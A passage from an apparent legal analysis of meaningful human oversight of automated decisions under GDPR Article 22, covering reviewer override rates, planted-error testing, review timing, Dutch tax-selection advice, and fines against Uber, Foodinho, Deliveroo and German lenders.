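This criticism matters particularly for Article 22 because the data subject loses protections when a reviewer passes the test. According to Mike, Sarra thinks the problem gets worse under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 14 requires competent human oversight of high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. A bank that complies may move its decisions outside Article 22. Applicants would then have the AI Act's narrower right to an explanation instead of the right to contest the decision and obtain human intervention, and they would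 gain very little in return if the oversight catches few errors.

One could reply that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. The article *Better together* links oversight to fairness in several ways, and counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness alongside non-discrimination. A refused applicant may well want a person to answer for the refusal, even if it stands. This argument supports review after a decision, when the applicant can talk to someone, better than it supports review by a clerk she never meets. A clerk's sympathy will also give an applicant little comfort if the clerk has not changed a result in two years.

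Others reply that people are needed where systems are weak. In a case study of lending, HIIG calls human judgement indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The Joint Research Centre's results don't refute this, because the professionals in its study had no information beyond what the models could use. But the results do suggest that judgement adds little when the reviewer only reweighs the same facts.

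The strongest answer to Green may be that he was describing bad working conditions as much as human limits. An organisation can change most of the pressures that discouraged the Polish counsellors, for example. But he is right that somebody should check whether a particular review works before relying on it. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend that organisations stop relying on individual overseers alone and monitor both overrides and outcomes. Under the Guidelines, a reviewer need only influence the result. To know whether that influence does any good, an organisation has to measure more than how often its reviewers disagree with the system.

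### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure for organisations to produce, but it can be seriously misleading. Suppose a bank's system rejects 1,000 applicants, and 30 of the rejections are wrong. Reviewer A changes 20 rejections to approvals, 18 of which were wrong rejections. Reviewer B also changes 20, but picks them at random. Both have an override rate of 2%, but Reviewer B would, on average, correct fewer than one of the wrong rejections.

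Since 3% of the rejections are wrong, B's 20 changes will include 20 × 0.03 = 0.6 wrong rejections on average.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2% |
| Wrong rejections corrected | 18 | 0.6 |
| Share of errors caught | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% | 0.6 ÷ 30 = 2% |
| Correct rejections changed by mistake | 2 | 19.4 |
| Wrong results after the review | 12 + 2 = 14 | 29.4 + 19.4 = 48.8 |

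Reviewer A roughly halves the number of wrong results. Reviewer B increases it from 30 with no reviewer to almost 49, and corrects no errors in just over half of such batches. Yet B changed as many results as A, so B plainly has "actual influence on the result" in the literal sense. The phrase only makes sense as part of the larger requirement that the oversight be meaningful.

A low override rate is equally hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. A perfect reviewer of these 1,000 files would change 30 of them, or 3%. If the system had made only two errors, a perfect reviewer would change 0.2%, and a reviewer who changed 2% would be making at least 18 mistakes. A rate that falls over time may mean that the bank has improved its system or that its clerks have stopped reading the files.

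A team's average can also hide reviewers who never change a result. If ten clerks handle the same number of files and one changes 20% of results while the others change none, the team's rate is 2%, but nine out of ten applicants had a reviewer who never disagreed with the system.

The bank cannot draw up the table above from its ordinary records. It never lends to the people it rejects, so it never learns whether they would have repaid and does not know which 30 rejections were wrong. It can instead use planted errors, as the Dutch authority suggests. It attaches the wrong result to some files whose correct result it knows, then counts how many the reviewer corrects.

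If it plants 50 wrong rejections and A performs as before, A will correct about 30 of them, while B, who changes 2% of all decisions, right or wrong, will correct about one. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to tell them apart, because A would correct about six and B would have an 82% chance of correcting none.

The bank should also plant some correct rejections, since a clerk who overturned every result would catch every planted error. A changes 60% of the wrong rejections but only about 0.2% of the correct ones, which means that A's decisions respond to what is in the file. B changes 2% of each. Measured by the gap between the two rates, B contributes no more judgement than a clerk who confirms everything.

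Planted errors also partly solve the problem of assessing reviewers when the system is good. As long as the system makes no mistakes, a careful clerk and an inattentive one look the same. A planted error gives the clerk a good reason to disagree, so the bank can see whether the clerk does so without waiting for a real mistake to harm someone.

The method has its own difficulties. Fifty files are enough to tell A from B but too few for fine comparisons, because a reviewer who catches 60% of errors in the long run could easily score anywhere between 46% and 74%. Planting 50 errors among 1,000 files also raises the share of wrong results from 3% to almost 8%, and clerks who meet more errors may become more alert than usual. If the planted errors are too obvious, such as an applicant born in 1875, the clerks will seem better at catching errors than they are. The bank must also use invented applicants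 or intercept the results, so that no real person receives a refusal it knows is wrong.

Planted errors, such as a misread income, also need a correct answer that nobody seriously disputes. The case of an applicant with three seasonal jobs and an irregular but decent payment history may not have one, because experienced lenders would disagree about it. The bank can't mark a clerk wrong for agreeing with half of them.

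## The stage at which a human must decide

The criteria describe who the reviewer is, what they know and what they look at, but don't specify when the review must happen. A clerk who would catch every planted error can therefore still open the file too late. The Guidelines give only hints about timing, such as the word "prior" in their loan example and the advice to record the stage of human involvement in the impact assessment.

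### Before or after the decision takes effect

A person can take part before the system produces its output, between the output and the decision, or after the decision has taken effect.

A person who takes part only before the system produces its output is usually involved too early. A bank employee who interviews an applicant and types her answers into the scoring system has worked on her case, but if the system then sends the refusal by itself, the employee had no chance to change the decision. Earlier involvement can amount to deciding if the person's judgement settles the result. When a teacher marks an exam and the university's software adds up the marks and records a fail for anything below 50, the teacher has in effect decided. A doctor whose rating of a patient's back pain is one of thirty inputs to a benefits formula falls between these cases. The doctor influences the result but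 can't tell what it will be and has no chance to alter it. The Guidelines call for someone who can change the decision, so the doctor's part is probably not enough.

In the ordinary case of the bank's clerk, the review comes between the output and the decision. The Dutch data protection authority describes it slightly differently in its advice to the government on automated selection, *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024). It treats the system's own choice as the "decision" and places the human between that decision and its consequences. It reasons that a computer could otherwise cause serious consequences for someone without making any "decision" for Article 22 to restrict.

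The word "reject" on the clerk's screen is a recommendation in one description and a decision in the other, but under both, someone must assess the case before the applicant feels any effect. The Dutch version makes the deadline clearer because it depends on when the consequences reach the applicant, not on when an employee signs something.

A review available only on complaint comes too late. Suppose a bank sends out 1,000 automatic refusals and offers a review to anyone who asks. Forty people ask, and an excellent clerk reverses 15 of the refusals. No human ever decides the other 960 cases, and the clerk assesses the 40 only after the refusals have been sent.

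This kind of review is the safeguard in Article 22(3), which applies because the decision was solely automated. If offering it were enough to take a decision outside Article 22(1), a bank could escape the article by complying with 22(3), and the safeguard would have no solely automated decisions left to apply to. The Dutch authority rejected a similar reading in the annexes to a letter to the country's tax administration, *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025). It wrote that human intervention after the decision does not by itself make selection by profiling lawful, because that would not fit the text or the principles of Article 22.

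In its letter, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025), the authority notes that the tax administration would rather call the earlier role a "meaningful human contribution", to distinguish it from the later remedy. The administration has a point, since the authority's use of one name for both makes it easier to offer the remedy and believe that it can replace the earlier review.

### A block that a human reviews two days later

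Suppose a payment company's software flags an odd transfer on Friday evening and blocks the customer's account. On Sunday evening, an employee with the authority, knowledge and data to decide reviews the case and lifts the block.

The employee's decision is not solely automated, but the block between Friday and Sunday is, because nobody assessed the case before it took effect. If the employee had confirmed the block instead, it would have been a human decision only from Sunday onwards. Article 22 restricts the block during the first two days only if it changed the customer's legal position or affected her in a similarly significant way in that time.

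The company will probably argue that the block was only a pause until a human could decide. That is persuasive if the pause does the customer no harm, as when a transfer arrives ten minutes late. But if the block lasts two days, a customer may miss a rent payment and a courier who needs the account to work may lose €240 in earnings, and lifting the block does not undo these harms.

The Dutch advice concerned public bodies, but it helps here. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens considers whether this kind of decision could significantly affect people, so one person's experience does not settle the question. The company therefore can't rely on customers who never noticed the weekend lockout. The authority also gives weight to repeated effects, which matters if the same customer is locked out every month. When public bodies demand money automatically, the authority wants the system to set aside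 any case in which a large or surprising sum, due at short notice, could force someone to take irreversible steps, so that the person can respond first. A payment company could similarly stop an unusual transfer while still letting the customer pay her rent.

Stolen money can disappear in minutes, so the need for speed is a good reason to automate. It may support one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), and it is certainly a reason to employ reviewers at weekends. But if a measure takes effect on Friday and a human reviews it on Sunday, it has still applied for two days without human review. The Guidelines set no maximum interval between a temporary measure and its review, so a company has to judge how long is too long. Uber's suspensions of drivers raise the same difficulty.

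### When the system chooses whom a human will examine

In many processes, a human examines only the cases that a system has selected. Suppose an employer receives 5,000 applications and its software shortlists 50. A recruiter reads those 50 carefully, interviews ten people and hires one. An inspector would find nothing wrong with the recruiter's work, but the software's ranking had already eliminated the other 4,950 applicants without human review.

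Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analyse such processes in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), using simplified examples based on real systems. They find five complications:

- Human input can be adequate in general while some people still receive a solely automated outcome.
- It is often unclear which step in the process is "the decision".
- It is also unclear whether a step counts as significant because of what it could do to people or only because of what it actually does to a particular person.
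- An automated step early on can rule out results that a human might otherwise have chosen later.
- Concentrating on the final step can distract from the earlier ones.

Binns and Veale doubted that courts and regulators would manage to draw clear, fair and consistent rules from Article 22 for many realistic processes.

The recruiter's case illustrates most of these complications. She has full authority over the 50 people on the shortlist and none over the other 4,950 applicants. The employer could let her open the complete list, but that wouldn't help the applicants who were passed over if she never did. She could read a random sample of their applications to see whether the software tends to miss good candidates, but most of these applicants would still have no human reviewer.

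When being selected is the burden, the positions are reversed. People flagged by a fraud system meet an investigator, who may clear them, while those it passes over seem to lose nothing. But the investigation can be serious in itself. An official who visits someone's home because a computer listed the address may decide carefully whether to stop that person's benefit without ever having decided whether the visit was justified.

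It therefore makes sense to examine each step separately, asking how it affects the people it selects and those it passes over, and whether a human assesses their cases before those effects occur. This is laborious if a process has ten steps. The Dutch authority's advice shows how to do it for a process with two steps.

### The Dutch advice on risk selection

The Dutch tax administration runs every income tax return through a set of selection rules. If no rule applies, the system issues the tax assessment automatically. The administration calls this the "green lane". If a rule applies, the return may go to an official. In March 2024 the government's lawyer took a broad view of how much of this process Article 22 covers, and the state secretary for taxation asked the data protection authority for a second opinion. The authority gave its opinion on 10 October 2024, without investigating how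 the administration worked in practice.

It accepted that the rules involve profiling. A rule that flags first-time homeowners because they often make mistakes applies an assumption about a group to one person. A system that marks 1% of people as risky has also profiled the other 99% as low risk. Choosing whether to flag a tax return is also a "decision".

The authority considers most selection to fall outside Article 22 because its effect is limited. Having to send in more information, wait longer or go through an ordinary check does not normally affect someone significantly. Neither does a higher chance that the tax office will find a real mistake.

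Selection alone can fall under Article 22 when it does more than bring in a human. This happens if the computer in effect decides who gets a home visit and the official does not know exactly how the selection rule works. It can also happen if the system automatically stores a person's risk label or shares it for other purposes, or if being flagged one year leads to flags and full checks in later years. A public body needs specific legislation for such selection, because the general Dutch exception for automated government decisions does not cover decisions based on profiling.

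Without such legislation, a public body may use automated risk selection only on five conditions:

- It has investigated the risk of discrimination in advance and dealt with it.
- It checks periodically whether discrimination occurs anyway.
- The consequences of being selected follow only after meaningful human intervention.
- Selection does not automatically have other significant effects.
- The person can learn enough about the selection.

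The official who intervenes must know how the selection process works and how it shapes the final decision. At a minimum, the official must check whether the assumption behind the rule holds in the individual case. For a first-time homeowner, that means checking whether she made the mistake that people in her position often make. The authority also ruled out selection by criteria that nobody can properly test, such as the weights in a neural network, because the person selected could not effectively challenge them in court.

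It then applied all this to the tax returns:

| What happens to the return | The authority's conclusion |
|---|---|
| No rule flags it, and the system issues the assessment | The assessment is solely automated and has legal effect, but does not rest on profiling. The Dutch exception applies, and general administrative law supplies the safeguards |
| A rule flags it, and an official checks it | Article 22 does not apply to the assessment, unless the official does not know how the rule works |
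| The flag has consequences of its own, apart from the assessment | Article 22 applies if these are significant and arise without meaningful human intervention |

The conclusion about unflagged returns is the most debatable. The authority separates the decision not to flag a return from the assessment that follows. Profiling determines only that no official will review the return, and the amount of tax comes from figures that the taxpayer, her bank or her employer supplied.

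This works well for a taxpayer who filled in her return correctly. One who forgot a €3,000 deduction will pay too much, and no official will notice because the system rated her return as low risk. She is in much the same position as the applicants the recruiter never saw. The authority partly recognises this problem elsewhere in the advice, saying that government should not use automation only to protect itself from mistakes, but should also detect signs of errors that hurt the citizen. If her error left no sign, though, a human will review her return only if she objects afterwards.

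### How the conditions relate to Article 22

The legal scholar Fatma Çapkurt criticised the advice in a Dutch law journal in April 2025. She found the five conditions hard to understand in light of Article 22, because they do not determine whether a decision rests solely on profiling. A member of parliament put the criticism to the government. The state secretaries for the interior and for justice, Van Marum and Struycken (2025), replied on 1 July in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*. They called it understandable that the conditions do not entirely match Article 22, because the authority had drawn them up for situations that the ban does not cover.

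That explanation suits the conditions on discrimination and openness, which a public body should meet whoever takes the decision, but it is less convincing for the other two. If significant consequences arise before a human intervenes, or follow automatically in some other way, the ban applies, and a public body without specific legislation breaches Article 22 itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained its list better in its 2025 annexes, where it linked some of the requirements to profiling and others to automated decision-making.

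Van Marum and Struycken also told parliament that, as far as they knew, public bodies used risk selection only to judge whether they needed to act, and that any consequences followed only after meaningful human intervention. They declined to commission a list of possibly unlawful algorithms, because selection tools that meet the authority's conditions fall outside the ban. Less than six weeks later, the authority wrote to the tax administration that it seriously doubted whether the administration's tools met those conditions.

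### The examination of the Dutch tax administration

The authority has had the tax administration under a special supervision arrangement since 2024. On 6 March 2025 it asked for details of every selection tool's purpose, criteria, privacy and fundamental rights tests, and potential risks. The administration answered on 17 April.

The authority counted more than 100 tools in use, the oldest dating from 1994 or 1995. The administration said that more than three quarters involved human intervention and almost 15% did not, and that it did not know whether a small number of others did.

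These figures don't show which tools were lawful. A tool whose results have no significant effect needs no human reviewer, so the 15% may have been lawful. For the other tools, the administration had reported only that a person took part, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens told it to find out whether that involvement was meaningful.

The state secretary for finance summarised the authority's three concerns for parliament in Ministerie van Financiën's *Verwerking en bescherming persoonsgegevens* (2025). The first was that the administration might not be able to show that its selection criteria were objective and lawful. The second was that it did not check regularly and systematically for discrimination. The third was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow selection, or that the administration could not yet show that it did.

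Much of this was due to poor records. The criteria came from general experience for 40% of the tools, and for almost 15% nobody had recorded the source. The administration had carried out an impact assessment for fewer than 10% of the tools, so for most tools an inspector had no assessment describing human involvement to compare with practice.

The authority demanded a plan by 1 December 2025 for testing all the tools. For each tool, the administration had to establish whether there was meaningful human intervention between the selection and any significant consequences. If not, it had to improve its information, training or working methods, or work out whether new legislation was necessary. The authority again warned about time pressure and unclear systems, adding that either could leave a decision solely automated.

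In a letter of 10 September, the state secretary agreed that the tests were necessary and pointed to work already under way, including bias measurements and an instruction for checking existing selection rules. The state secretary also defended the tools as essential for answering people quickly while preventing errors and fraud.

The administration delivered its plan, *PID Selectie-instrumenten* (2025), on time. The plan listed 102 tools and gave 13 of them high or very high priority. The administration aimed to test 40 tools, including those 13, by 31 December 2026. Testing one tool in the first phase would take an estimated 264 working days, spread over several teams. The plan expressly excluded repairing past decisions made with tools that failed the tests. A taxpayer whose return had received only a token review would therefore get nothing from the project, even if it found the fault.

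On 23 February 2026, in *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), the authority called the plan a solid basis for improvement. It said that success would depend on how the administration carried out the plan, and that delay could lead to heavier enforcement.

In an annex, *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, the authority criticised the plan's definition of meaningful human intervention for relying heavily on whether the official could judge if the selection was justified. The authority also wanted the official to have all the relevant data and to be able to consider individual circumstances, change the result and take the final decision.

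The correction was right, though the administration might reasonably have felt unfairly treated, because it had taken its definition almost word for word from the authority's own 2024 advice. An official may rightly conclude that an unusually large deduction for medical costs deserved a closer look, and then refuse the deduction without reading the receipts. That official has reviewed the system's selection but has let the selection determine the tax decision.

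The plan had listed the risk that the administration might not be allowed to use sensitive data to test its tools for bias. In September 2026, however, the authority told the finance ministry that the administration may do so in exceptional cases (Monterie, 2026, *Belastingdienst mag bijzondere gegevens gebruiken voor discriminatiecontrole*).

On 11 November 2026 the government sent parliament the authority's report on the period from 2024 to mid-2026, with a covering letter that called it sharp and clear, according to 1848.nl's *Staat van de gegevensbescherming bij de Belastingdienst* (2026). The administration fell short on ten of the twelve points examined and still could not demonstrate meaningful human intervention, according to Dagblad010's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). As in the Uber appeal, this is a failure of proof, and some of the administration's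 officials may well be reviewing returns properly. The authority called for extra investment, and a spokesperson for the administration said getting data protection in order everywhere would take several more years.

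## Fines and orders by national authorities

The Dutch authority has so far demanded a plan from the tax administration, approved it and criticised the progress. By contrast, it fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for decisions that it found were made without any human involvement. Other European fines over automated decisions have been much smaller, and authorities have mostly imposed them because people had no proper way to obtain a human review afterwards or received no adequate explanation.

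### The fine on Uber

Uber's software tracked how drivers behaved on the road and how customers rated them. It temporarily blocked a driver's account if it flagged possible fraud, such as taking an unnecessary detour to increase the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to a temporary block, or to permanent removal if they persisted. Blocked drivers can't accept rides, so they earn nothing through the app.

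The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens decided on 17 August 2026 that these were solely automated decisions, and announced the fine four days later. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, cooperated on the case. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority based its conclusion on the "complete absence of human intervention". The breaches took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since ended them.

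The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* lists this as a breach of Article 13, which covers what a controller must tell people when it collects their data. The published summary does not divide the fine between the two breaches, as PPC Land points out, so readers cannot tell how much of the €825 million is for having no reviewer.

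The case began when 171 French drivers turned to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation. According to the CNIL, the organisation filed a complaint with it on their behalf in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021. *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps, dates the complaint to 2019. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment leads a cross-border case. Uber's is in the Netherlands.

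The CNIL helped check the evidence and examine the draft decision, and the Dutch authority coordinated the fine with other European regulators. The decision therefore has more support than a single authority's reading of Article 22 would, although it does not bind a court.

The drivers' complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States without adequate protection. The three fines total more than €1.1 billion. The authority ruled on the automated decisions last, about four years after the period it had examined.

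The GDPR caps a fine for this kind of breach by a large company at 4% of its worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. Uber's fine was about 1.85% of its turnover, or 46% of the maximum. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, Reuters) ranks it second among all GDPR fines, behind the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. PPC Land calculates that Uber's fine equals about 72% of the total GDPR fines that authorities across the European Economic Area imposed in 2025.

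The regulator found no human reviewer, so it did not need to examine authority, competence or data to reach its conclusion. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* nevertheless treats the case as a sign that regulators increasingly look at reviewers' authority, the timing of their review and the records they leave. The announced findings support only the point about timing. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". On that view, an appeal after a driver has lost access to the app comes too late to prevent a breach.

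The authority announced the fine without publishing the full decision or, as Kaamel notes, stating whether Uber had relied on one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). If it did, it most likely relied on the contract exception. Uber could argue that it needs to stop fraud quickly to run its service. That is a fairly good argument for a temporary block but a poor one for removing a driver over low ratings, because a rating that has been low for months can wait another day for a person to review it.

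### Uber's answers

Uber disputes some of the facts, considers the fine disproportionate and has appealed. No court had made a final decision when the European Data Protection Board published its summary on 8 October 2026.

Uber told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). Uber added that its current process includes human reviews and lets drivers appeal. Neither point rebuts the finding about 2018 to 2022, but a court could take them into account in setting the amount of the fine, since a company that has already fixed a problem needs less pressure to do so.

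The most important factual dispute is over permanent deactivation. The authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently removed drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations. If Uber can prove on appeal that people reviewed these cases, the court will have to judge the quality of that review, including what the reviewers knew, what they saw and whether they could keep a driver on the app.

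Uber lost a similar argument in 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found too little evidence that its staff in Kraków had done more than a symbolic review of suspected fraud. That judgment concerned permanent deactivation for fraud, whereas the authority's findings on fraud cover only temporary blocks, so the two decisions do not conflict. But the judgment does indicate that Uber will need records of individual drivers, including some whom a reviewer decided to keep despite their ratings.

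Uber also says its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. As with the payment company's weekend block, the question is whether a suspension significantly affected the driver while it lasted.

PPC Land considers that cutting off earnings meets this threshold "without much argument". That seems right for a three-day block, which could cost a full-time driver half a week's income, but it is less obvious for a 20-minute block on a quiet afternoon. Uber has not publicly said how long "brief" is, and an average would not be enough to decide the question. If 90 suspensions lasted ten minutes each and ten lasted four days, the average would be under ten hours, although no suspension lasted close to that. The court would need to know how many drivers lost a shift or more.

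Uber argues that the breach affected few drivers, and says that in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe because of low customer ratings. This figure covers one year and one of the two grounds for deactivation. If the other years were similar, the total for 2018 to 2022 would be about 630. That total would still exclude the drivers whom the software suspected of fraud.

The figure also makes it hard for Uber to argue that it had too many cases for routine human review and so needed a computer to decide. The 126 drivers in a year work out at roughly one deactivation every three days across the whole continent. A single employee could have handled them all, with plenty of time to telephone each driver.

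The fine amounts to about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers. The authority calculated it from turnover because an amount that would ruin a small taxi firm would have little effect on a company of Uber's size. The drivers do not receive the money, but Sterling reports that PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

The appeal could take years, and the final amount may be quite different. Uber is also still contesting the 2023 and 2024 fines. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026 had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies.

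### Couriers in Italy

Five years before the Uber fine, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, decided two cases within six weeks, one against Foodinho, part of the delivery group Glovo, and one against its competitor Deliveroo. Both companies used software to rate couriers and assign orders. The ratings affected who could book the better shifts, so a courier with a low score might keep an account and still get little work.

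Garante's *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), dated 10 June, fined the company €2.6 million. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* calls it the authority's first decision on the algorithmic management of gig workers and reports that Foodinho breached Article 22(3). The company had no proper procedure for couriers to obtain human intervention, express their point of view or contest the software's decisions. The authority ordered it to create these safeguards.

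The Garante relied on Article 22(3), which concerns review after a decision. It wanted couriers to be able to reach a person who could reconsider the result, but it was not requiring a person to approve every shift and order in advance.

This distinction makes sense for assigning orders. A dispatcher doesn't have time to study each courier's circumstances before a delivery has to go out, and losing one order is a small matter. A low score that keeps a courier off the busiest shifts for weeks is much more serious, but the courier can wait a few days for a review and still benefit from a correction. Removing a courier from the app is rare and severe enough for a human to decide first, as the Dutch authority expected of Uber.

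On 22 July 2021, the Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in its *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021), partly because the company had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and managed shift bookings. It also ordered Deliveroo to check periodically that its systems' results were correct and accurate, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection authority fines 2 food delivery companies non compliant processing*.

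A periodic check and a human review catch different mistakes. Suppose the software penalises the courier whenever a restaurant cancels an order. An engineer who compares thousands of couriers' scores may discover this, while a reviewer who looks at one complaint may take it for a single error. But the engineer will not find out that one courier missed three shifts because the company had recorded the wrong telephone number.

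Foodinho challenged its fine, and a court in Milan annulled it as excessive. In September 2023 Italy's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation, overturned that judgment and sent the case back. The dispute was about the amount of the fine, so the courts gave no guidance on what a human reviewer must do.

By then the Garante had already opened a second investigation of Foodinho, on its own initiative, after a courier died while making a delivery. It sent a specialist unit of the Guardia di Finanza, Italy's financial police, to inspect the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023 (Garante, 2024). A third inspection followed in July 2023, after a report about how the couriers' app handled personal data. The inspectors had the power to access databases, which is one of the few ways to compare a company's description of its reviews with what happened in individual cases.

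On 13 November 2024, Italy's privacy authority fined Foodinho €5 million for unlawfully processing the data of more than 35,000 couriers. When the company blocked or deactivated an account, it sent the courier a standard message. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, these messages did not mention that couriers could contest the decision or ask the company to restore the account.

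If a company never tells people that they can ask for human review, its reviewers will see very few cases, however good they are. If it blocks 1,000 couriers' accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and only five couriers discover that they can object, even perfect reviewers will leave at least 95 mistakes uncorrected. A controller that reviews every case before deciding does not rely on data subjects to object.

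Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* again lists Article 22(3) among the provisions the company breached, which is discouraging more than three years after the first fine and order. But it also lists the rules on lawful processing, sensitive data, transparency, security and impact assessments, and the case involved couriers' biometric data, such as images for facial recognition. The Garante would probably have imposed a substantial fine even if Foodinho's human review had been faultless.

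The fine works out at less than €143 per courier. The orders may have cost Foodinho more, since it told the authority the changes were technically complex and asked for extra time. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that the authority extended both deadlines by 90 days, from 30 to 120 days for deleting biometric data and from 60 to 150 days for the other requirements.

### Credit refusals in Germany and Austria

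The German fines over automated credit decisions concern a different duty, the duty to inform customers. On 30 September 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 on a financial company whose software had refused several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit records. The commissioner fined the company because it did not adequately fulfil its duties to inform these customers when they asked why, and did not find that an employee should have approved each refusal.

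Berlin's commissioner had fined a bank €300,000 on similar facts in May 2023. The bank's software rejected a customer's online credit card application despite a good credit record and a regular high income. When the customer asked why, the bank described its scoring method only in general terms.

A vague explanation also weakens any later human review, because the customer can't say what is wrong with the refusal and the employee who handles her objection will probably just reread the same file. Authorities can show more easily that an explanation was missing than that a review was poor, because the customer already has the bank's letter.

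In September 2025 Austria's data protection authority ruled that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22, according to PPC Land. The same month, an Austrian court reached an apparently opposite result when it cleared the employment service's job-seeker score.

The results are easier to reconcile after the SCHUFA judgment. The employment service employed and trained the advisers who used its score, whereas a credit bureau normally sells its score to banks, shops and energy suppliers and neither trains nor supervises their staff. If someone argues that those businesses draw strongly on the score, the bureau will usually have no evidence of its own about how their employees use it.

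A score can also determine whether a customer meets an employee. PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld a regulator's order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes. If the company cancels a visit after a bad result, its salespeople, like the recruiter with a shortlist, can use their judgement only on the people the software has not ruled out.

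### Comparing the sanctions

These cases suggest that large fines have concerned decisions with no human involvement, so fines have seldom depended on whether a reviewer had adequate authority, competence or data. As a test of this hypothesis, the table also includes three cases in which people took part.

| Case | Human role | Main objection relevant to automated decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
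| Uber, 2026 | None, according to the authority. Uber disputes this for permanent deactivations | No human involvement, too little information | €824,990,000, under appeal |
| Foodinho, 2024 | Messages about blocked accounts omitted the right to contest them | Missing safeguards, alongside many other breaches | €5 million and orders |
| Foodinho, 2021 | No proper procedure for human review | Missing safeguards | €2.6 million and orders, with a dispute over the amount |
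| Deliveroo, 2021 | Software rated couriers and assigned work | Too little openness about the algorithms | €2.5 million and orders |
| Hamburg financial company, 2025 | None before the refusals | Inadequate explanation | €492,000 |
| Berlin bank, 2023 | None before the refusal | Inadequate explanation | €300,000 |
| Austrian credit scoring, 2025 | The score itself fell under Article 22 | Unlawful automated scoring | Ruling against the scoring |
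| Austrian job-seeker score, 2020 | Advisers had the final say | No suitable legal basis, no guarantee that advisers would depart from the score | Ban, which a court annulled |
| Portuguese exam monitoring, 2021 | Lecturers decided what to do about a score | No guidance on reading the scores, among other problems | No fine |
| Dutch tax selection tools, 2025 | Officials took part for most tools | No proof that their involvement was meaningful | Plan for testing every tool |

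The cases support the second half of the hypothesis well. None of the six fines depended on whether a reviewer had enough authority, competence or relevant data. National authorities did examine these questions in the last three cases, and responded with a ban, criticism and a demand for a plan.

The first half is weaker, because only one of the fines is large. The highest after Uber's is €5 million, which Foodinho incurred for a long list of breaches. The amounts also reflect the size of the companies. At the same 1.85% of annual turnover as Uber, a business with a turnover of €50 million would have paid €925,000, more than the two German fines combined. The table therefore can't show that authorities consider the absence of a human hundreds of times worse than a missing explanation.

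Comparing companies with public bodies is also misleading. All six fines went to companies, while the three cases with human reviewers concerned an employment service, a university and a tax administration. Article 83(7) of the GDPR lets each country decide whether its authority may fine public bodies. Austrian law does not allow it, so the Austrian authority could not have fined the employment service however poor its advisers' reviews had been. The Dutch authority can fine the tax administration and has done so over other matters, so we can infer more from its choice of a plan instead of a fine.

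The difficulty of proof probably explains much of the rest. An investigator can show that no human took part by comparing the time of the software's alert with the time of the block. If they are two seconds apart in 10,000 cases, little doubt remains. But the investigator needs workloads, training records, screens and a sample of files to show that a clerk's review was token, and must then persuade a court that the clerk fell short of a standard that has no numerical limits. Courts can deal with missing evidence by ruling against the controller, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did with Uber, but an authority that wants to defend a fine on appeal will usually prefer a breach it can prove itself.

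In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints, then about €650,000, over software that analysed emotions in recorded customer calls and ranked the callers. Employees could use the ranking to decide whom to call back, so people took part in the decisions. But the authority objected mainly to the bank's legal basis and to what the bank had told its customers, and the fine did not depend on how well the employees assessed the ranking.

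Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties after the Amsterdam appeal, but these arose in a private lawsuit and concerned information for drivers rather than the quality of the review, so they are not a counterexample either.

This pattern gives companies an incentive to use token reviewers. A delivery company whose software deactivates couriers automatically could hire ten reviewers with time to investigate, or one person who approves every deactivation within seconds. An investigator would have to prove that those quick approvals involved no real review, and no authority in these cases has fined a company on that ground. Until one does, the single approver will look like cheap protection, especially to a company that has read about Uber's fine but not about the tax administration's plan.

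## Efforts to make the test more exact

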